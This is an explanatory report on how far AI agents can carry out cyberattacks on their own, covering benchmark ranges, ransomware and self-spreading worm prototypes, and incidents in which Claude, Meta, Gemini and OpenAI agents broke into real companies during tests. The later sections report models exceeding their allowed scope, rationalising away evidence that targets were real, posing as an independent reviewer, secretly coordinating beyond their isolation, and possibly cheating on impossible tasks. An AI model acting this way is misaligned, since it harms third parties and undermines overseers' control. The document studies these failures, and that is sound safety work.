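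Poor recovery was also more common than the table suggests. In 92 of 115 judgments, the judges found no meaningful adaptation after a failure. Agents often changed the command or the program but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. For example, they repeatedly assumed that the password for one account would work for another, and tried it with different tools. In at least one clear exception, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a failing approach, chose a different one and completed the objective.

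Giving agents more freedom didn't always make them worse at recovering from failed steps. In the scenario that began on a workstation, the share of judgments that found no adaptation rose from 25 percent with the expert's steps to 100 percent in the fully autonomous mode. In the scenario that began on the server, it was already 100 percent with the expert's steps. A good list of steps helps an agent plan but may not help it recover when a step fails.

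These diagnoses are rough. At least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs, and no human expert checked their conclusions. One more run is not counted because a provider's cybersecurity filter stopped a judge from reading the log. But Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test built around complete attacks, supports the general picture. It describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix their own errors.

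### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The best-known cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It consists of about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the agent starts without any passwords. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Its staff set the goal and arranged weaknesses in the network that together formed a route to it.

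AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

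A newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the newer models were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

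The newest results come from Zero Energy, a much harder range. Unlike in the earlier ranges, its builders tried to secure the network and didn't plant a way in. They spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and its computers run software that detects and blocks attacks.

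AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The second count leaves out runs that didn't finish, so it may slightly overstate GPT-6 Astra's success rate.

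| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful run | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute hasn't yet tested models from other companies on this range.

The testers gave the agents nothing but a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes the technical report's finding that the agents "built or repaired their own tools", which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. This is good evidence that an agent can build an attack tool because it needs one, without a person asking for it. The tools were probably much smaller than VoidLink, since they only had to get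 past particular obstacles in one network.

Zero Energy was also somewhat easier than its designers intended because a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The testers had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The models' safeguards were also off, so someone with an ordinary account might not get the same help.

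The range tests compared models, not ways of organising agents, so they can't show whether a larger team would have been faster. Zorz reports that the institute thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

### Which failures shrink with better models

Some simple failures depend heavily on which model is used. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model Lohrasbi and colleagues tested, sometimes couldn't format its output as the executor required, and it made little progress. The newer models got much further with the same scaffolding.

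Models have also become better at keeping track of long tasks. AISI has a separate set of hacking tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. If this continues, a single agent will lose track of a long task less often, which may weaken one of the main reasons for using several agents.

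Planning and recovery also seem to be improving. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned from different systems. This is very different from trying the same wrong password with tool after tool. But the institute hasn't published an error count like the one by Lohrasbi and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better plans and how much from having the time and money to keep trying.

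There is less evidence that models have stopped misreading results. The agents in Zero Energy had to recover one specific piece of secret data, so they could tell fairly easily whether they had succeeded. Claude could not check many of its findings this way in the 2025 espionage campaign.

### Tests without defenders

The tests differ in what the agents had to build and how well the networks were protected, but no one responded to the attack in any test.

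| Test | Tools | Who set the goal | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAESAR | Supplied tools, with some new exploits | Contest organisers | None |
| Lohrasbi and colleagues' network | New scripts and existing programs | Researchers | None |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | No tool-building like that in Zero Energy | AISI | None |
| Zero Energy | Existing tools, and tools that the agents built or repaired | AISI | Automatic protection on the computers, but nobody responding |

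As in RAND's re-test, the agents could fail repeatedly without anyone stopping them. On a real network, a security team could cancel a password or disconnect a server, which would also make the agent's record of the network wrong. The failures that Lohrasbi and colleagues found would therefore probably hinder a real attack more than a simulated one. The median run took 15 hours, which would also give a security team time to react if somebody was watching.

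*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, reports a rare test with an active defender. Attackers' success rates fell to between 0 and 55 percent when an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. These are a vendor's own figures, and the range is so wide that the result must depend heavily on the network. They suggest that a defence can work without a person reacting as fast as an agent. But a company can't cut off connections as freely as researchers can in a test network, because its employees need them.

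*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated security testing, concludes that existing test networks are too small, simple and static to support general claims about large companies. Zero Energy, for example, has no cloud services, no real users and no old equipment. A real company may still be easier to break into, because an old server that nobody remembers can be the simplest way in, and a user can give away a password. The results are better evidence of what the models can do against one fairly well-built network than of how many companies they could break into.

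Most of these tests also record little beyond whether the agent reached its goal and how quickly. Nie and colleagues point out that success alone doesn't show whether an agent stayed within the scope of its task. In a closed test network, an agent that goes beyond that scope may do no harm and still get a full score.

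## Programs that carry a goal and then run without an operator

GTG-1002's operators returned every few hours to approve the next stage of an attack. Some programs run without stopping for approval. A person writes in a goal once and starts the program, and a language model works out the steps as it runs. Researchers have built two such programs in laboratories. In summer 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for another, which appears to be the work of criminals.

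Malware that needs no operator is much older than language models. In 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. But *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that such worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so they stop spreading when people fix the flaws those exploits use. In the newer programs, a model can write the attack code for each machine while the program runs.

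### Ransomware 3.0, or PromptLock

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York University prototype that contains written requests to a language model instead of most of the usual attack code.

The researchers wrote the goal and the broad plan. They divided the attack into four phases, wrote a request for each task, and defined three things the program could do with a victim's files: copy, encrypt or destroy them. The model wrote the code, picked out the files that seemed most sensitive, chose what to do with them and composed the ransom note. The model had a lot of help with the encryption, because the request specified the method and outlined the code.

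Raz and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each type of machine, with ten sensitive files in each set. The program was already on the machine when each test began, so the tests didn't cover the break-in. They also didn't cover any negotiation over a ransom.

The smaller model identified 63 percent of the sensitive files and the larger one 69 percent. Both did much worse on the controller, where the important files were often technical settings, which are less obviously valuable than a password list. The models almost always chose the action that the researchers considered right for the machine. Depending on the model, copying worked in 50 to 70 percent of runs, encryption in 80 to 90 percent, and destruction in 90 to 100 percent.

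The smaller model's encryption figure is less impressive because it followed the specified method correctly in only one of its eight successful runs. An attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to match the mistake, but Raz and colleagues warn that in rare cases nobody could recover the files. The attacker would then have nothing to sell back to the victim. A person checking the code might catch the mistake before running it, but this program worked without an operator.

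The larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files, and completed that task in only 10 to 40 percent of runs. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, the program continued after the refusal and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The refusal only made the ransom note less personal. A refusal stops a program like this only if later steps depend on the refused step.

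The prototype became famous by accident when the security company ESET (2025) announced in late August 2025 that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal. ESET had seen no attacks and suspected a proof of concept or unfinished work, but the discovery still alarmed the industry. On 3 September, ESET added that the New York researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. A university spokesperson confirmed the mix-up in Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

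ESET still calls PromptLock the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a reasonable description of the software, but nobody has reported a victim. As with VoidLink, experts with only the program could work out much of what it did, but not who had made it or why. Even so, SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reports that some criminals were already using AI for extortion.

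### A self-spreading program in a test network

Unlike Ransomware 3.0, which stayed on one machine, the program that Guan and colleagues presented on 2 June 2026 could copy itself to others. Most of the team worked at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that they wanted to understand the threat before criminals did. The team has restricted access to the code and withheld many details.

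The researchers gave the program the goal of spreading through a network. The program used an open-weight language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The model examined each machine, looked for a weakness, and wrote an exploit or adapted a published one. The researchers also supplied extensive scaffolding, including a memory, security guidance and tools for common actions. Some of these tools installed new copies of the program, because the model kept making mistakes when it wrote that part itself.

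The test took place on an isolated imitation of a company network, with 33 virtual machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, with no human involvement, the program produced these average results:

| Result | Machines, out of 33 |
| --- | --- |
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 |
| Gained administrator-level access | 23.1 |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 |

The program therefore copied itself to about 62 percent of the network. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but it exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure is the share of the machines whose weakness it had identified.

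The counts are otherwise fairly trustworthy. The program could change its own code, so the researchers didn't rely on its logs alone. They also checked the machines directly for signs of access and running copies. These checks are stronger evidence than a model's judgment that a step worked, which was often too generous in the tests by Lohrasbi and colleagues.

The program succeeded in only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a machine. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable approach but wrote faulty code or used a tool incorrectly. The program got as far as it did partly because other copies could try again after one failed.

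Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. The program gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. This shows that a model can use information newer than its training, which matters because many organisations take weeks or months to install a security update. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out an exploit by itself, because the program could read published instructions for exploiting two of the flaws.

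The network was also easy to attack because every machine had at least one weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The university's article claims that current defences are not ready for such a program, but the experiment didn't test any. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the results as better evidence of the program's ability to adapt than of its ability to operate unnoticed. It adds that installing security updates, cancelling credentials and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the spread.

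Guan and colleagues also describe the program as self-sustaining, because it can run its model on machines it has taken over. But in the main experiment, all the copies used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the program had to set up its own model on a captured machine and start a copy of itself, and it succeeded in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. The program did fairly well in both experiments, but the researchers did not test whether it could spread across the whole network while running its model on captured machines.

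### The agent that Symantec captured

Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In summer 2026, someone sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent, apparently expecting a working model to carry them out. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, calls this practice LLMjacking, in which attackers use someone else's model and the owner pays for it.

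The operators had written the agent's goal, which was to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The operators also supplied about 74 tools. The model was to plan the attack and choose which tools to use, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking for approval. The design mainly combines existing attack tools and has less new code than the two laboratory prototypes.

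The decoy recorded the instructions but did not execute the attacker's tools. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the operators intended and how they designed the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent broke into anything. Symantec's researchers say the stolen model "plans and drives the attack", which describes how the agent was supposed to work. The operators may well have used the same instructions with real models, since few people would assemble 74 tools just to send them to one unknown server. But neither Markovic nor Poireault (*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, 2026) reports any victims.

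The figure of 100,000 is also only an upper limit. If each step took ten seconds, a full run would last more than eleven days. The stolen access would have to keep working all that time, and the model would have to keep track of what it had done. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but they came from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were searches for exposed models or attempts to use stolen keys, so little can be learned about this agent from the total.

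A day after the instructions arrived, the decoy received a script for installing mining software in a request from another address. If the same people sent both, part of their operation relied on an existing program that the model did not have to write.

Google's discovery of exploit_agent is better evidence that criminals can make such a design work, because the system's agents ran exploits without waiting for a person. The table compares the three programs.

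| | Ransomware 3.0 | Self-spreading prototype | Agent captured by Symantec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the goal | Researchers in New York | Researchers, mostly in Toronto | Unidentified operators |
| What people supplied | The order of the tasks, a request for each, and three possible actions | Scaffolding, security guidance and tools, including some for installing copies | About 74 tools |
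| What the model did | Wrote code, selected files, chose an action and wrote the note | Looked for weaknesses and wrote or adapted exploits | Was meant to plan the attack and choose tools |
| Where it ran | On prepared test machines | On an isolated network | The instructions reached a decoy that ran none of the tools |
| What the evidence shows | Most tasks worked once the program was on a machine | The program could spread through an undefended network | Design and intent |

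### Old techniques and other people's models

None of these attacks relies on a new kind of break-in. Symantec's researchers say this of the agent they captured, and Raz and colleagues trace ransomware back to 1989. Sophos (2026), a security company with more than 625,000 customer organisations, reports that AI mostly helps attackers and defenders carry out familiar operations faster, and describes the evidence of entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". If the techniques are old, many existing defences should still work against them.

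Because the techniques are old, there is good reason not to panic about any single attack, but they can do a lot more damage if they become cheap. A complete run of Ransomware 3.0 used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues estimate would cost $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. They think this could make small victims worth attacking. But the estimate covers only the work on the victim's machine, and someone would still have to get in and collect the money. Symantec thinks a finished agent also lowers the skill an attacker needs.

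A program that depends on a model stops working if it loses access to one. This is a real obstacle to using commercial models, because a provider can close the account and a victim can block the connection. Raz and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly because they expected cloud providers to block the requests and suspend accounts or revoke keys.

Stolen access weakens that obstacle, because an attacker who loses one hijacked model can look for another. But the owner may notice the bill or close the service, and the attacker can't be sure what they have connected to. The operators of Symantec's agent unknowingly sent their entire design to a security company.

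A program that uses a local model, as the self-spreading prototype does, does not depend on a provider, but it needs machines powerful enough to run the model. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network filled this role, and copies on weaker devices had to send their requests to a stronger one. A small office may have no suitable machine. If a network has several, defenders would have to find and disconnect all of them, because any that remained could still serve the other copies.

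This hardware requirement may not last. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports Anthropic's forecast that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between internet-connected gadgets without human help. But a model small enough for a gadget might make too many mistakes to spread far. The smaller model in Ransomware 3.0 made more coding errors than the larger one, although it refused less often.

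For now, attackers who use stolen or local models depend on computers that someone else owns. The AI company can do much less to stop them, so stopping them is left to the owner of the hijacked machine, who may not know it is running a model.

### An absent operator is different from an absent human goal

These programs attack "without human intervention" in the sense that nobody is present during the attack, but a person still decided what the attack was for. Suppose the owner of the photo folder tells an agent to sort any new pictures every night, then goes on holiday for a month. The agent will sort pictures the owner has never seen into folders the owner never named. It is still doing what the owner asked, and a different instruction would have produced a different result.

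The same reasoning applies to Symantec's agent. If it broke into a company that its operators had never heard of, the agent would have picked the company, but on their instructions to find targets. They had set the aim, given the agent a general rule for choosing targets, and authorised as many as 100,000 steps in advance by telling it not to ask for approval. GTG-1002's operators made similar decisions one stage at a time.

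An agent also sets smaller goals along the way. It may decide that it needs a password and spend an hour looking for one, although nobody mentioned passwords. It needs the password only as a step toward the goal that a person gave it.

An unwanted result does not prove that the agent had a goal of its own. If Ransomware 3.0 encrypted files so badly that nobody could recover them, that would undermine the extortion, but the likely explanation would be a coding error. Better evidence of an independent goal would be an agent that repeatedly worked towards something its instructions neither asked for nor required.

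*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes a related distinction between people deliberately releasing self-copying agents and agents copying themselves on their own initiative. Agents have attempted the latter in controlled tests, but they face additional barriers in doing so. The self-spreading prototype belongs in the first category because its makers built it to spread. Its success shows that a model can do much of the work involved, but not how likely a model is to start unasked.

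However, the person who sets a program's goal may not be able to control the program. Once it has spread to many machines, its author may be unable to stop it, and the copies could keep running after the author has been arrested or has lost interest. Because the Toronto program can change its own code, a later copy could, in principle, end up with different instructions from the ones the researchers wrote, and might no longer serve the goal they created the program for.

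## A test goal applied to real companies: Anthropic's three incidents

An agent can also attack people its makers never intended as targets, without any change to its instructions. In 2026, testers gave several Claude models the goal of finding a hidden piece of text in a simulated network, and the models entered the systems of real companies while looking for it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three such incidents. The company had started looking for them a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, and four involved the same organisation. Anthropic managed to reach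 two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the hidden text. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters Anthropic adds to its released products. They got into real companies' systems by basic means, such as weak passwords.

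Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't show how likely a model is to attack a real company when it has the chance, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had both an open connection and a model with a reason to look beyond its assigned target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident that the first search missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

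### What each model made of its target

| Model | How its reasoning described the real target | What it did | What ended the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a harmful package and entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
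| Internal research model | Part of a replica, until it recognised a company's name | Broke into one company | The model stopped |

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the text. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it recognized that the company's website was real and had real users, but it treated the site as part of the exercise because the name matched and the test network could reach it.

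Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed the concern because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections and took the real date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

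The model then took more than a thousand actions to get an account with the registry, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems ran the finished package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. One of them exposed its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. Nobody had asked the model for such a package, although Anthropic thinks publishing one inside the simulation may have been the intended solution.

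The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then reached the internet and ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. After breaking into one company, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

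### A false belief or disregard of the evidence

People set the goal in every run, and Anthropic found no sign that a model pursued its own goal. The testers also chose a target, but the models replaced it with another. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had approved an attack on a real company, whereas the operators of the agent that Symantec captured had told it to find new victims.

A mistaken belief about a goal's scope can lead to this even if the goal stays the same. Suppose the owner of the photo folder asks an agent to delete the blurred pictures and tells it the folder is a copy, when it holds the originals. If the agent deletes them, it is following the owner's wishes and relying on the owner's mistake. But if new photos keep arriving from the owner's phone, and the agent remarks on how realistic the copy is and keeps deleting, the owner's mistake is only part of the explanation,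 because the agent has also ignored signs that the folder is not a copy.

The Claude models made two kinds of mistake about scope. Mythos 5 and the internal model wrongly concluded that their targets weren't real. Opus 4.7 got that right but wrongly concluded that it had permission.

It is hard to know what a model believes, and its written reasoning is not a reliable guide. Anthropic therefore replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether the model would act differently. If it attacks only because it takes the target for a simulation, strong signs that the target is real should stop it.

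Mythos 5 did badly in this test. Adding signs of a real internet just before it settled on its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. It gave up its original route for publishing the package only when told explicitly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its actions did depend on whether the target was real, but it needed near certainty before it stopped. This is disregard more than simple error, because a person who thinks a target may well be real has reason enough to leave it alone.

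Mythos 5 also interpreted the evidence one-sidedly. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1 percent of the time. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent.

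Opus 4.7 reacted to different evidence. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays, and in 67 percent when a record showed that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This supports the view that the model really believed it had permission. But it had hardly tried to check, since it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of replays. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

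These results are rough. Language models graded most of the answers, and the wording of a question could change the reply. The replays also began partway through an attack, so a model may have continued partly because it had already started. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states and found weak signs of unspoken doubts in Mythos 5, but it considers this evidence inconclusive.

### How much the model that stopped deserves credit

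In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. In replays that started from the point where the model had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop looks more like luck.

If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, since a model that has explained away one sign may explain away the next. Most stretches also wouldn't contain a clue as strong as a real company's name, and the model never stopped when a made-up name was used instead.

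The model gave up much more readily when it had a way to do so. Anthropic replayed the incident with a command that let the model end a broken task without a penalty, and the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to quit seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine.

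The goal people had set was therefore part of the problem, even though it was harmless. It gave the models something to find but, in these two runs, no working way to report that they couldn't find it.

### People's mistake or the model's

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information, and a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack something. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly argues that no model had decided to break out and that Claude simply believed what it had been told.

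Similar incidents at other companies support the containment reading. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Huo (2026), a radio reporter, attributed the incident to human error and stressed that the model had not hacked its way out. Meta's brief statement gives no basis for judging whether its model misunderstood the exercise or ignored signs that the target was real.

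OpenAI disclosed a further case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Irregular told Martin that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests. Because models from four developers reached real companies through one testing firm, the test setup is the obvious place to look for a common cause.

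That explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Opus 4.7 also concluded that its target was real, but carried on. If Google's account is accurate, the outcome depended partly on the model. But Google had a reason to present the case favourably because, as Willison notes, it had known about the hacks since July and disclosed them only after a newspaper asked.

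The agents' behaviour in a late July test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to blame on a false statement, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get a software project to accept malicious code, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. The attempt failed, and the institute is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Willison found the attacks unsurprising given the open connection and missing filters, which puts much of the responsibility on the testers.

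By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the July incidents as both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models, which had reasoned towards a convenient conclusion and been willing to do harm for a narrow task. In September, the company added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

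The September assessment also weakens the suggestion in July that newer models might behave better. Anthropic ran its models 150 times each in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent of its runs, far more than any other model. The rate was 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31 percent for Opus 5, but only 22 percent for the older Opus 4.7. The newer models did better in a separate test of whether they would try to leave a sandbox. They also took harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as fake, which it was.

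Mythos 5's poor judgement stems partly from a decision made by people at Anthropic. The company trained two versions of the model, one of which had early exercises that taught it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A checkpoint that later received more of this training showed less biased reasoning than the released model.

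Both readings are needed, but they don't fit every incident equally well. The testers gave Opus 4.7 a fictional target with a real company's name and stated no limits, so their errors explain much of what it did. Such errors explain less of what Mythos 5 did. It had correctly described its plan as unacceptable on the real internet, then continued despite a long series of signs that it was on the real internet. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for its own investigation.

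Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task can be solved, and to state its limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. If testers say there is no internet access and that turns out to be false, the model has to work out what they would have wanted. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if a connection exists. But the model may not keep following it for a whole run, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the replays, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

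## Agents that chose their own target: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, when they should have been taking a security test on other software. No person had named Hugging Face as a target, and many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. This makes the intrusion harder to explain as a misunderstanding than Anthropic's incidents, which it prompted the company to look for. In those incidents, each model acted alone and misjudged whether its target was real or whether it had permission.

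OpenAI has described the intrusion in two ways that seem to conflict. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which traces them to a goal people set. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, warns that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions can be true if people set the goal and the agents decided how to pursue it.

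### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to write an exploit for a specified flaw in a program and use it to retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure how well a model can hack, so during the test it switches off the filters that block such requests in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI meant each to work alone and without access to the wider internet.

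METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

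Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw can't give an attacker access to the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was almost fifty times as likely to come up as one of the others.

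According to METR, the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had found correct answers to all but 22 percent of the tasks, so if the creators are right, the models must have found some of those answers in other ways. An agent that got a flag by cheating on an earlier task could therefore have looked like one that had solved it.

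### How isolated agents came to cooperate

OpenAI's containment failed, and the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, and others replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part.

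Training had probably prepared the models for this cooperation, though nobody had planned it. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. When it later searched its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channel. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed had left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI believes that training then reinforced this behaviour, making a message board a more obvious idea in July.

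### How the agents assigned work

About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer then became an important coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments that the recipients often split up and passed on. METR estimates that while the newcomer was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

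So even a leading coordinator directed only part of the work, and its only authority came from other agents' cooperation. Unlike the agents in researchers' test networks, which had fixed roles, these agents volunteered, recruited others or joined a group already at work.

They also developed rules that let an agent declare itself the owner of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent on the team, which had a copy, announced a countdown to give others time to object and then restored the file. The owner later thanked that agent.

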